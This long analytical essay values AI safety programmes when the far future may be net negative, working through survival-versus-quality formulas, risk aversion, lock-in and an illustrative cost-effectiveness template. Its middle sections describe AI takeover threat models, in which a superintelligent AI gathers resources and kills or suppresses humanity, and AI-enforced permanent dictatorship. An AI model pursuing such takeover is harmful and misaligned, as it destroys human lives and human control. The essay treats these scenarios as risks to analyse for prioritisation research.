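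This half of the argument is less convincing, because turning back leaves all the climbers alive, whereas extinction kills the people on whose behalf the donor is being cautious. Pettigrew says many readers will take his result as a reason to reject the longtermist's theory of value, or the view that only consequences matter. He doesn't know what to conclude himself. He says he wants the paper only to make people think harder about risk, not to change where anyone gives.

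### Which outcome is the worst one

A risk-averse donor needs to decide which outcomes to be averse to. In a 2023 analysis for Rethink Priorities, Laura Duffy compared causes under several kinds of risk aversion, using Buchak's formula among others. She counted only people living in the next 120 to 180 years and assumed that their lives would be about as good as ours or slightly better. Extinction is therefore among the worst outcomes in her model, whereas in Pettigrew's model it prevents the worst outcome.

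Duffy modelled twelve hypothetical projects to reduce existential risk, each costing $100 million, and the table shows two of them. The more reliable project has a 90% chance of affecting the risk, and any effect has a 90% chance of being good. For the less reliable project, these chances are 20% and 55%, but it achieves about twice as much if it succeeds. The figures are healthy life-years gained per $1,000, adjusted for each attitude to risk. Those outside the first column are approximate because Duffy reports them as powers of ten.

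| Cause | No risk aversion | Slightly averse to having no effect or a bad one | Strongly averse to unclear effects on the risk | Moderately averse to bad states of the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More reliable project | 188 | 2 | 130 | 25 |
| Less reliable project | 47 | −16 | −25 | 5 |
| Cage-free campaigns for hens, with low weights for hens | 73 | 50 | 40 | 80 |
| Bednets against malaria | 19 | 20 | 16 | 20 |

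The less reliable project is rated as harmful once the donor is averse to making things worse. The reliable one stays positive but falls behind bednets in one column, though a different formula for the same attitude scores it at about 32. The report says that aversion to bad states of the world makes existential risk work look better relative to other causes, but in its own figures the reliable project's lead over bednets shrinks from tenfold to 25%. Cage-free campaigns score well throughout, even with the low weights.

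None of this tests the sign of the far future, which Duffy deliberately left out. But her distinction between a donor who fears bad outcomes and one who fears causing them shows a way to avoid Pettigrew's conclusion. Suppose a donation to either of his charities determines whether humanity survives in one case in 100,000, and the donor applies the same formula to the difference the donation makes. For a donation to the charity working against extinction, the chance of bringing about the miserable future counts as a loss of about 15 million life-years, while the chance of bringing about the happy one counts as a gain of only about 10,000. Donating to the charity that raises the risk looks a hundred times worse than that, because it might destroy the happy future, so the donor funds neither.

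Risk aversion isn't one attitude, then, and an analyst who applies it has to say which outcomes it concerns. Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty* reports a similar split over insects, which may not be able to feel. One kind of risk aversion makes helping them more attractive, and two other kinds suggest the opposite. Rethink Priorities now plans to use several decision theories, since it doesn't find the arguments for any one of them decisive. *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving* argues that aversion to risk and aversion to unknown probabilities can each be a good reason for a donor to support several organisations instead of only the most promising one. That limits the damage from a wrong guess about the sign, but someone who splits a donation evenly between the safety programme and the health charity still bears half of the programme's −95.

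### Why hardly anyone favours raising the risk

Some pessimists think extinction would be the lesser evil, but almost none conclude that anyone should make it more likely. They have several reasons, some of which depend on whether the future is good or bad.

The plainest objection to extinction is the harm to people alive now. Most of the 8 billion want to go on living, and nobody has the right to kill them, whatever their descendants' lives would be like. As a limit on what we may do to people, this objection holds whether the long-term future is good or bad. It is much weaker if an analyst only adds the deaths to the sum, because a bad enough future outweighs them. In the last row of the payoff table, the deaths count for 5 units against 100.

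Cooperation with people who have other values also matters, whichever side is right about the future. Nearly everyone wants humanity to survive. If a pessimist spent a million dollars raising the risk of extinction and an optimist spent a million lowering it, their efforts would roughly cancel out, when both could have funded work to make the future less cruel. Pessimists are a small minority and have more to gain than most from a general habit of compromise. The argument relies on other people compromising too.

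Moral uncertainty, by contrast, is partly doubt about the sign. Someone who acts on a view that extinction is better, with 60% confidence in it, has a 40% chance of helping to permanently destroy almost everything of value. This reason against acting gets weaker as confidence grows, but common sense limits that confidence, because a long argument for killing everyone is probably mistaken.

Attempts to cause extinction would also probably fail, and might leave the survivors in a poorer and more brutal world. Suppose the future is worth −10, and an attempt has a 1% chance of ending it and a 99% chance of lowering its value to −12. The expected change is 0.01 × 10 − 0.99 × 2 = −1.88, so the attempt does harm in expectation even if the pessimist is right. If the future is worth +10 and failure again lowers its value by 2, the expected change is −2.08. This argument against trying applies whether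 the future is good or bad, but it depends on how likely failure is and how much damage it does. Even a successful attempt using AI might not help, because an AI that killed everyone could go on to cause suffering itself.

The last reason is only for pessimists. People who want to reduce suffering depend on others to take their concerns seriously, and any association with violence would discredit them for a long time. Raising the risk of extinction would therefore set back their own aim. This reason applies when the sign is negative, the only case in which someone who cares about suffering would be tempted to raise that risk.

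These are reasons not to cause extinction, and most of them don't oblige anyone to fund its prevention. Cooperation is also a reason not to obstruct the people working to prevent it, but a pessimist can leave them alone and spend the money on something else.

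## Separating effects on survival from effects on quality

So far, a programme could change the long-term future only by changing the probability of extinction. Many AI programmes would also change how good the future is if humanity survives, which adds a second term to the formula:

value = D × (L + H − kS − U) + P × Δ(H − kS)

P is the probability of survival with the programme, and Δ(H − kS) is the change the programme makes to the value of the human future. Suppose a programme raises the probability of survival from 95% to 96% and improves the future by 2 units. If H − kS is 90 without the programme, the programme is worth 0.9 + 1.92 = 2.82. If H − kS is −10, it is worth −0.1 + 1.92 = 1.82. The second term is 1.92 in both cases because making a bad future 2 units less bad is worth as much as making a good one 2 units better.

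The bracket should contain the value of the future without the programme's improvement. An analyst who uses the improved value there and the new probability of survival in the second term counts part of the benefit twice.

MacAskill and Guive Assadi use almost the same formula in *Beyond Existential Risk* and call its terms "existential impact" and "trajectory impact". Their P is the probability of avoiding any existential catastrophe, so preventing a permanent dictatorship can fall under their first term. In this report it falls under the second, because people survive in a dictatorship.

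The two effects can conflict. In an example from the same paper, governments could eliminate a 1% risk of extinction from bioweapons by forming a strong world government, but its authoritarian rule would make the future 5% less valuable forever. Under Bostrom's "Maxipok" rule, altruists should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, so they should support the world government. But if the future is worth 90 and extinction zero, the formula gives 0.9 − 4.5 = −3.6, so the world government would do more harm than good.

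If the future may be bad, expressing a change in its quality as a percentage can give the change the wrong sign. Taking 5% off a future worth −90 gives −85.5, which makes the loss of freedom look like an improvement. Entering the change as −4.5 units avoids this and gives the world government a total of −0.9 − 4.5 = −5.4.

The second term doesn't depend on whether the future is good or bad overall, but it does depend on moral views. A change that adds 20 units of happiness and 4 of suffering is an improvement only if k is below 5. Someone who thinks creating happy lives adds no value will count only the part of a change that prevents miserable ones.

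### The AI lock-in argument

Greaves and MacAskill use effects on quality to answer pessimists. Their argument starts from "persistent states", which are conditions the world would stay in for an extremely long time once it reached them. Extinction is one such state, and civilisations run by AI systems with different goals are others. If the world could soon settle into one of several persistent states, anyone who changes the odds between them has a lasting effect, even though the effects of most actions may fade over the centuries.

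They describe two ways of reaching an AI-run civilisation. In a takeover, a superintelligent AI gathers resources and removes threats to its plans, so it kills people or permanently suppresses them. In what they call entrenchment, an authoritarian country builds superintelligent AI first and uses it to dominate the world. AI police and soldiers make rebellion impossible, and before the ruler dies, he hands control to an AI that shares his goals. Software can copy itself and doesn't age, so either regime could last as long as civilisation does. Both would probably settle space, because more resources help with almost any goal, and both might want an enormous workforce.

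If a large civilisation will exist whatever we do, we can try to make it better even if its existence would be worse than having no civilisation. For example, a 1% chance of raising its value from −100 to −60 units is worth 0.4 units. Greaves and MacAskill add that this reasoning doesn't require the total view, because the population is about the same size either way.

The argument is strongest for entrenchment, where people survive. If an AI takeover kills everyone, the value of the resulting civilisation is included in U, and preventing the takeover counts under the first term. Suppose the human future is worth −10 and L is negligible. If the AI civilisation would be worth −60, the bracket is 50 and a pessimist has a strong reason to prevent the takeover. If the AI has no experiences and creates no beings that have them, U is zero, the bracket is −10, and the pessimist has no such reason.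 So for a deadly takeover, the reply works only if the AI civilisation would be worse than ours. Greaves and MacAskill argue that its AI workers might well have moral status, but that doesn't show they would fare worse than beings under human control.

Some work could also improve an AI civilisation without making it less likely. Forethought's *Supplement* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with Philip Trammell, suggests choosing the goals we give AI systems so that a superintelligence that disempowered humanity would still produce a good future. The expected benefit from cases where it killed everyone is a third term, (1 − P) × ΔU. With P at 96%, raising U by 25 units adds one unit to the programme's value.

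Greaves and MacAskill also estimate the cost-effectiveness of AI safety and policy work. They assume at least a 0.1% chance this century of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction or worse, and suppose that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. On these assumptions, if there would be 10^14 future lives, every $100 spent does as much good as saving 100 lives. They concede that no hard evidence supports these inputs.

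A pessimist can't adopt that result unchanged, because it counts each future life as equal to a life saved today. Suppose instead that preventing the catastrophe raises the average value of a future life from −0.5 to −0.4, where a life saved today counts as 1. The benefit falls to a tenth, or 10 lives per $100. That is still 400 times their figure for malaria nets, 0.025 lives per $100. The AI work therefore remains more cost-effective than malaria nets in a bad future, provided that the spending achieves the improvement and the improvement lasts.

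### Whether anyone can improve the future predictably

One objection is that everything short of extinction eventually fades, including dictatorships and moral reforms. MacAskill and Assadi call this persistence scepticism. They answer that AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, because it can keep backup copies of itself and check its current goals against the originals. Space settlement might also make the distribution of power permanent, since enormous distances make a star system easier to defend than to attack. They think such lock-in is at least as likely this century as extinction. Smaller events could also lead to lock-in. A dictator might hold power for 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, and have advanced AI by the end.

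These mechanisms make it plausible that a regime could last, but it is harder to know which actions today would lead to a better one. Greaves and MacAskill imagine someone in the Middle Ages who wanted to help the far future and might have supported spreading Christianity by force, when the growth of science might have mattered most. They still think it is too pessimistic to insist that AI safety work is no more likely to succeed than to backfire. That is a fair answer for a narrow goal, such as getting an AI system to follow instructions, but less convincing for giving beings better lives a million years from now.

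A pessimist who focuses on improving the future's quality may therefore replace doubt about whether the future is good with doubt about whether a given change would improve it. Suppose a reform will make the future either 2 units better or 2 units worse, and the probability of an improvement lies between 45% and 60%. The expected change is then between −0.2 and +0.4, and the decision rules from the last section apply again. The second term avoids the doubt about sign only if the analyst has better grounds for predicting the change than the total, which is more likely for a ban on a particular form of cruelty than for a new world constitution.

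Forethought considers quality work 10 to 100 times less tractable than survival work, meaning the same effort solves a smaller part of the problem. A company can do alignment research on its own, and a foundation can stockpile protective equipment, but rules for digital minds or space settlement usually need international agreement. Some of these questions will arise only after AI systems have taken over much of the research, so early human work on them may be irrelevant or have unexpected effects.

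Its main reason for optimism is that work on AI takeover also seemed hopeless a decade ago and now supports dozens of organisations. This growth shows that a neglected field can attract money and staff, but not that the risk of takeover has fallen, which one would want to know before expecting the same success elsewhere.

### Survival against quality, 2025–2026

In March 2025, the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, held an *Existential Choices Debate Week*. Readers voted on whether the next donor or worker would do more good by lowering the risk of extinction than by improving the futures in which we survive. They marked their answers on a scale from disagreement to agreement, and many explained their choice in the *Discussion Thread*.

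Their reasons show why a voter's position on that scale reveals little about whether they expect the future to be good or bad. One voter agreed with the claim mainly because of a "dim view" of how tractable quality work is. Another thought the future would be negative on average and said that lowering extinction risk "just multiplies" the loss. A third also suspected that survival would do more harm than good, but was so unsure whether anyone can improve the future that they voted only somewhat below 50% agreement. Someone optimistic about the future could vote the same way because they thought quality work was more neglected.

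"Beyond Extinction", a post by researchers at Rethink Priorities listed on the EA Forum's page for the week, proposes extending their earlier model of extinction risk. In the new model, a programme could change the path of risk, the path of value, or both. The model would also account for how long each effect lasts. For example, if each of the next 10,000 years is worth 1, a 1% improvement adds 100 if it is permanent but only 1 if it disappears after a century. The gains are the same if each year is worth −1 and the programme makes it 0.01 less bad. The post gives no results, so it doesn't settle whether it is better to work on reducing risk or on improving value.

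Five months later, the research organisation Forethought published the series that made the fullest case for quality. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, multiplies two quantities:

value of the future = Surviving × Flourishing

Surviving is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. Flourishing is the expected value of the future if we avoid that loss, as a share of the best future we could feasibly achieve. If Surviving is 80% and Flourishing is 10%, removing all the risk adds 0.2 × 0.1, or 2% of the best feasible value. Raising Flourishing to 100% while Surviving stays at 80% adds 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. Raising Flourishing by 2.5 percentage points would add as much value as removing all the risk.

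The Forethought supplement then adjusts for how neglected and tractable each problem is. It puts the room for improvement in Flourishing at about 100 times that in Surviving. Its rough guess is that Flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected but 10 to 100 times less tractable. Taken literally, these figures favour work on Flourishing by a factor of 10 to 1,000. The supplement concludes only that the two are of at least comparable priority, which is sensible given how rough the inputs are.

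The supplement assumes that Flourishing is currently positive, "so that it is valuable to raise rather than lower" Surviving, but its formula works without that assumption. If Flourishing is −10%, raising Surviving by one percentage point loses 0.1% of the best feasible value, while raising Flourishing by one point still gains 0.8%. So the case for improving quality depends less on optimism than the series makes it seem.

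These labels can mislead when the future is bad, though. The supplement counts a future as a failure to survive only if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. A future full of suffering is much further from zero, so it counts as survival with negative Flourishing, and replacing an empty universe with such a future would raise "Surviving".

The supplement also considers which worlds a survival programme would save. Suppose half of all possible worlds are well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and Flourishing at 19%. The rest are badly run, with a risk of 38% and Flourishing at 1%. If a programme prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that it did so in a badly run world, so the expected Flourishing of the worlds it saves is 1.9%, compared with 10% across all worlds. If Flourishing is instead 25% in the well-run worlds and −5% in the badly run ones, the average across all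 worlds is still 10%, but the average across the saved worlds is −3.5%. An optimist about the future as a whole could then be wrong to fund survival work. The supplement also gives one reason to expect the risk to be higher in worlds with better futures. If clever software can do much more with the same computing power, AI takeover is more likely, but the good future it would destroy is also larger.

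MacAskill says the series is generally about making good futures better rather than avoiding futures worse than nothing, although he thinks s-risks might be the top priority on some values. He explains this focus in a footnote. Under moral uncertainty, he gives suffering about 4 to 10 times the weight of happiness. He expects people to miss chances to create good things more often than they create bad ones, and he thinks s-risks are hard to reduce. He therefore suspects that work on the upside usually has priority, but he is "far from certain".

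A future with five units of happiness for each unit of suffering could have positive or negative value, depending on which weight in that range is used. Bad futures can also dominate the expected value even if they are less likely than missed opportunities.

MacAskill and Assadi discuss futures that are worse than nothing more directly in *Beyond Existential Risk*. They consider the view that goodness has an upper limit, which a happy civilisation of 100 billion people would nearly reach. If badness has no such limit, then in the worst future all of the roughly 10^22 reachable star systems could be used to produce suffering. Any chance of that future above about one in 10^22 would make human survival bad in expectation. They treat this as a problem for the view. A reader who finds an upper limit plausible, as many people do, could instead take it as an argument for pessimism.

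*Mitigating Extinction Risk Isn't The Only Reason to Work on AI* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), a guest essay published by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that moral errors reduce expected value more than extinction does. Nearly every past society committed atrocities its members failed to recognise, so it would be suspicious if ours were an exception. Greater power makes such errors more harmful, and AI might preserve them. Bentham's Bulldog worries more about wild animals than farmed ones, because most people dislike the suffering on factory farms but want to keep nature as it is. Better advice from AI systems might not help, since most people who already believe they should give up meat still eat it.

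The historical argument gives good reason to expect serious errors, but the essay doesn't estimate how much value they would destroy or how much of that loss anyone could prevent. It says only that it would be surprising if nothing could be done. The same history weakens the case for survival. The more likely people are to use their power cruelly or carelessly, the lower H − kS is before anyone improves it, and the less extending that future is worth.

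### Sorting AI work by its dependence on the sign

The two-term formula shows which kinds of AI work a pessimist and an optimist could both fund:

| Kind of work | What it mainly changes | Does its long-term value depend on the sign? |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing human deaths, for example from pathogens designed with AI | The probability of extinction | Yes |
| Aligning AI systems with human aims | The probability of extinction, and quality | Partly |
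| Preventing conflict and threats between AI systems | Quality, with or without humans | Very little |
| Protecting digital minds | Quality, with or without humans | Very little |
| Preventing seizures of power | Quality | Little, unless it also changes the risk of extinction |

Preventing deaths also benefits people alive today, whatever the long-term future is like. It can affect the quality of that future too, because survivors of a disaster may build a different kind of society. MacAskill lists preventing such disasters as one way to steer humanity's course.

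Alignment is the most disputed entry. The debate week defined "our" extinction as the end of all intelligent life originating on Earth, so it would not count as extinction if an AI killed every human but survived. Using that definition, one voter in the *Discussion Thread* classed almost all work on AI existential risk as improving the future. Another ignored the definition because it differs so much from the usual meaning of extinction. An organiser suggested counting a takeover as extinction if the AI wasn't conscious or morally valuable, but a participant objected that voters would then need to agree on what is valuable.

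Alignment that prevents a deadly takeover belongs in the first term under the definition used here. A pessimist about humanity might still support it if they expect the AI's civilisation to be worse. But an AI that reliably does what people want can also carry out their worst plans. Bentham's Bulldog warns that developers may produce systems that follow the morality of 21st-century humans instead of a better one. Someone who expects human aims to cause vast suffering among animals or digital minds therefore needs to ask whose aims the system will serve, and whether it could help people revise them.

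Pessimists have a reason to prevent conflict and threats, which could cause suffering on a vast scale, as the section on future agents' aims explained. Optimists have one too, because fighting between rival groups may waste resources that could support good lives. The main doubt is whether anyone knows how to prevent conflict and threats. MacAskill mentions that many people who work on s-risks have come to think they are clueless about how to reduce them.

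Protecting digital minds seems good whether their lives are the best or the worst part of the future, but people disagree about what would protect them. With too few rights, they might suffer as property. With full voting rights, as Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill point out in an essay from the *Better Futures* series, they could soon outnumber human voters and control most of society. If human values have some special importance, nearly everything of value would then be lost. Rights could also affect how many digital minds people create. If a law makes each mind's life less bad but leads developers to build twice as many, total suffering could rise. An analyst should therefore estimate the law's effect on total suffering as well as on the average.

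Preventing a seizure of power seems to improve the quality of the future rather than the odds of survival, since a dictator needs subjects and may want many of them. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post based on MacAskill and Assadi's paper, argues that many bad lock-ins would leave the future less than a tenth as good as it could have been, and so would count as existential catastrophes themselves. This is mostly a dispute about definitions, and it doesn't affect the arithmetic here, because the formula separates outcomes by whether humans are alive.

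A more serious difficulty is that dispersing power can increase other dangers. The world government in MacAskill and Assadi's example reduces freedom but stops terrorists from killing everyone. Bentham's Bulldog fears extreme concentration of power, but also a space age in which many competing powers must spend their resources on conflict or rapid expansion. A programme that disperses power might make a cruel dictatorship less likely and war between AI systems more likely. Suppose it cuts the chance of a dictatorship worth −100 from 5% to 3%, raises the chance of a war-torn future worth −80 from 2% to 4%, and would otherwise leave a future worth 20. The lower risk of dictatorship adds 0.02 × 120 = 2.4 units and the higher risk of war subtracts 0.02 × 100 = 2, for a net gain of only 0.4 units before multiplying by P. If the programme also raises the risk of extinction by one percentage point,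 an optimist whose bracket is 90 should reject it, whereas a pessimist whose bracket is −10 would still count it as a gain.

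## A complete valuation of one AI safety programme

This programme is invented and its figures are illustrative. It costs $100 million and lowers the probability that AI causes human extinction by one in 100,000. The 8 billion people now alive have 40 years left on average, so L is 3.2 × 10^11 life-years. If humanity survives, later generations will have 10^16 life-years of happiness (H) and 10^15 of suffering (S). Both are in units of equal intensity, and a life-year of happiness is as good as an ordinary year for someone alive today.

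L stays the same at every k. This assumes that people may judge for themselves whether the good in their lives makes up for the bad, and most want to go on living. An analyst who also applied a k of 20 within those lives might conclude that many aren't worth continuing.

### Checking the inputs

The one in 100,000 is an average that already allows for failure and backfiring. It works out at one basis point (0.01 percentage points) per $1 billion. Laura Duffy's analysis for Rethink Priorities included nine hypothetical projects that she didn't consider implausible, and their expected cuts in risk ranged from 0.2 to 7.2 basis points per $1 billion. One basis point is fairly cautious by that standard. But the lowest figures Shulman and Thornley use for AI, pandemics and nuclear war together imply that $1 billion would cut the risk of a global catastrophe by only 0.025 basis points. All these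 figures are judgements. A smaller cut in risk could make the programme a poor use of money, but it wouldn't change whether survival counts as good or bad.

H has a published precedent in Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who assumed that a population of 10 billion would live on Earth for another 1.6 million years, about as long as *Homo erectus* lasted. That makes 1.6 × 10^16 life-years, which they rounded to 10^16 when calculating costs. The rounding matters little if every life-year is good. But using 1.6 × 10^16 here without also increasing S would raise the break-even weight from 10 to 16.

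S has no such precedent. A tenth of H is a convenient value for S because it puts the break-even weight at 10, which is within the range that people defend.

### Adding one consideration at a time

If only people now alive count, the programme is worth 0.00001 × 3.2 × 10^11 = 3.2 million life-years, or about $31 each. That is about a third of the $100 that *Axiological Cluelessness* gives for the best global health charities. A programme to make childbirth safer in Tanzania cost about $80 per life-year gained, according to *Costs and cost-effectiveness of the Safer Births Bundle of Care intervention*. A table in that paper gives a cost of $143.80 per disability-adjusted life-year averted. The text gives $31.20, which would about match the AI programme, but 31.2 seems to be the number of such years averted, in thousands.

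The AI programme's advantage depends on D. If the cut in risk is smaller than about one in 320,000, the charities at $100 do better.

If we include later generations at k = 1 and assume that nothing of value follows extinction, another 9 × 10^15 life-years are at stake. The programme is then worth about 9 × 10^10 life-years, at a cost of roughly a tenth of a cent each. People now alive account for about one part in 28,000 of that total.

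At k = 10, the happiness and weighted suffering of later generations cancel exactly, which leaves the 3.2 million life-years gained by people now alive, at $31 each. The first step gave the same result, but this one is much more sensitive to k. Raising k to 10.1 subtracts a billion life-years, about 300 times the gain to people now alive. At k = 20, the programme is worth about −10^11 life-years.

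The replacement value U can make survival valuable again. Suppose an AI civilisation that followed human extinction would contain no happiness and 2 × 10^14 life-years of suffering, a fifth as much as in the human future. At k = 10, U is −2 × 10^15 and the programme is worth about 2 × 10^10 life-years. If U were +2 × 10^15, the programme would instead be worth about −2 × 10^10. Because U also depends on k, raising k to 20 changes U to −4 × 10^15 and the programme's value to −6 × 10^10. Leaving U at −2 × 10^15 would wrongly give −8 × 10^10.

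Finally, suppose nothing replaces humanity but the programme also reduces future suffering, S, by one part in 100,000, or 10^10 life-years. At k = 20, with survival nearly certain, this adds about 2 × 10^11 to the programme's value, raising it from −10^11 to +10^11.

The table gives the results in life-years, and all of them are illustrative:

| What the valuation includes | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
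|---|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive only | 3.2 million | 3.2 million | 3.2 million | 3.2 million |
| Later generations too, with nothing after extinction | 90 billion | 50 billion | 3.2 million | −100 billion |
| Later generations, with a suffering AI civilisation after extinction | 92 billion | 60 billion | 20 billion | −60 billion |
| Later generations, nothing after extinction, and a cut in S | 100 billion | 100 billion | 100 billion | 100 billion |

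The last row is the same at every weight because the programme's two effects on suffering cancel. It adds 10^10 life-years of expected suffering by making survival more likely and removes the same amount by making the future less cruel, leaving only the extra happiness.

A very small change in probability can cut S by this much. If half of S comes from a 1% chance of a disaster with 5 × 10^16 life-years of suffering, lowering that chance by two in 10 million is enough. *Axiological Cluelessness* makes a similar point, that if the expected value of the future is zero or less, the existential risks with astronomical stakes are those that are also s-risks. It adds that these may be harder to reduce than other existential risks, which would make the argument depend more on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs. Nobody could check whether a programme had changed a probability by two in 10 million,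 or in which direction. If the programme raised S by one part in 100,000 instead, its value at k = 20 would be −300 billion life-years, and the break-even weight would fall from 10 to 5.

### What a weight between 5 and 20 allows us to conclude

Suppose the analyst can defend any k from 5 to 20 but has no reason to favour any part of that range. If nothing follows extinction and the programme doesn't affect the quality of the future, it could be worth anything from +50 billion to −100 billion life-years. Its value is close to zero only if k is almost exactly 10, so the analyst can't conclude that the programme is worth roughly nothing.

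Averaging doesn't settle the question either, because the sign of the result still depends on which unit is fixed. If happiness is the fixed unit and every k from 5 to 20 is equally likely, the average k is 12.5 and the programme is worth −25 billion life-years. If suffering is the fixed unit and every value of happiness from a twentieth to a fifth is equally likely, the average corresponds to a k of 8 and the programme's value is positive. Rethink Priorities warns, in describing its cross-cause model, that a probability distribution can give false confidence when it replaces ignorance with a somewhat arbitrary choice.

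Uncertainty about the forecast widens the range. If S could be anywhere from half to twice the figure used here, the programme could be worth anything from +75 billion to −300 billion life-years.

The 3.2 million life-years for people now alive don't depend on k. For later generations, readers who set k below 10 should count survival as good on this forecast, and readers who set it higher should count it as bad. The answer would be positive across the whole range from 5 to 20 if a replacement with no happiness contained at least half as much suffering as the human future, or if the programme cut S by at least one part in 200,000. These conditions concern AI systems and the programme, so research might make some progress on whether they hold even if people never agree about k.

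Whether to fund the programme also depends on the decision rule. If its only long-term effect is on survival and nothing follows extinction, maximality permits either funding it or leaving the money unspent. Bracketing sets later generations aside and recommends the programme over the health charities, because it costs $31 per life-year and they cost $100.

### A reporting template

Health economists already have a standard for reporting valuations. Husereau, Drummond and colleagues (2022), in *Consolidated Health Economic Evaluation Reporting Standards 2022 (CHEERS 2022) statement*, list 28 items, including the alternatives compared, the time horizon, the discount rate, every input with its range, and how uncertainty affects the findings. They also ask whether the researchers had an analysis plan and who paid for the work. All of this is useful for AI risk, but a valuation of extinction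 risk needs a few more entries. The template below contains the entries that matter most for the sign, filled in for the illustrative programme:

| Entry | Illustrative programme |
|---|---|
| Decision | Spend $100 million on the programme, or give it to health charities at $100 per life-year |
| Effect on extinction | One in 100,000 less likely, averaged over success, failure and backfiring |
| Whose lives | People now alive, then all later beings, reported separately |
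| Time horizon and discount rate | About a million years, no discounting |
| After extinction | Nothing of value; alternative with 2 × 10^14 life-years of suffering |
| Forecast | H = 10^16, S = 10^15, in units of equal intensity |
| Suffering weight | 5 to 20, with break-even at 10 |
| Credences | One forecast of H and S; no probabilities within the range for k |
| Decision rule | Maximality, with the result of bracketing alongside |
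| Effect on quality | None; alternative with S cut by one part in 100,000 |
| Result for people now alive | 3.2 million life-years, about $31 each |
| Result with later generations | +50 billion to −100 billion life-years |
| What would reverse it | k crossing 10, a bad enough replacement, or a small change in S |

Discounting greatly reduces the size of the total but has little effect on whether it is positive or negative. Millett and Snyder-Beattie found that discounting future benefits at 1% to 5% a year shrinks the benefit of reducing extinction risk by three to five orders of magnitude. In this example, a rate of 1% cuts H from 10^16 to about 10^12. But it shrinks S by the same factor, so the break-even weight rises only from 10 to about 13, and a k of 20 still makes the total negative.

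### A checklist for reviewers

A reviewer can ask seven questions about any valuation of this kind. Each comes with a sign that the analyst skipped it.

1. Whose lives count? The analyst writes about "lives saved" without giving a separate figure for people now alive, or leaves out animals and digital minds without a reason.
2. What replaces humans? An AI kills everyone and then disappears from the calculation.
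3. Which forecast? There is a detailed estimate of how many people will live and no estimate of how much they, or any other beings, will suffer.
4. Which weight? The analyst refers to "net welfare" without saying how much happiness makes up for a unit of suffering. In practice this usually means a k of 1.
5. Which credences? The text says that nobody knows whether the future will be good, but the spreadsheet contains 50%, or a bell curve that nobody justifies.
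6. Which rule? A recommendation follows directly from a set of expected values, or the midpoint of a range turns up as the final answer.
7. Which effects? The programme is supposed to change how AI systems behave, yet the only thing it changes in the model is the probability of extinction. Another sign is that the programme can never backfire.

Husereau and colleagues strongly discourage using their checklist to score studies, and the same caution applies to these seven questions. An analyst who answers six but skips the second may still get the wrong sign, so a score of "six out of seven" would mislead. Husereau and colleagues suggest writing "not applicable" or "not reported" where an item is missing. They also distinguish good reporting from good methods, and an analyst can answer all seven questions clearly with poor numbers.

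We can try this on a published case, *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (Hazem, 2026). Hazem, a first-year university student, estimated that one more early-career safety researcher does as much good as donating about $5.1 million a year to GiveWell's recommended charities. He intended the estimate to be sceptical. His calculator is public, his rule is clearly expected value, and he says whose lives he counts. He puts the number of people at stake at about 90 billion, which includes future generations, discounted for the risk of extinction from other causes.

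The model mostly leaves out the other answers. Nothing replaces humanity in it, and it doesn't forecast suffering, so there is nothing for a weight to apply to. The programme affects only the probability of catastrophe, and the commenter Michael Dickens pointed out that the model omits the possibility that safety research does harm. Another commenter, Eliezer Yudkowsky, wrote that the whole difficulty is making one's impact positive. Both comments are about D, and nobody in the discussion asks whether the 90 billion lives would be good.

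Hazem later added a correction saying that he had used a 0.75% probability of AI catastrophe and attributed it to the forecasting group Samotsvety, whose published figure was 25%. He now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. Replacing 0.75% with 25% would make the result roughly 33 times larger. The missing forecast could matter more, since about 80 billion of the 90 billion people haven't been born. If their lives were on average a tenth as bad as a life saved today is good, they would cancel out the value of saving the 8 billion people now alive. If their lives were any worse, the result would be negative.
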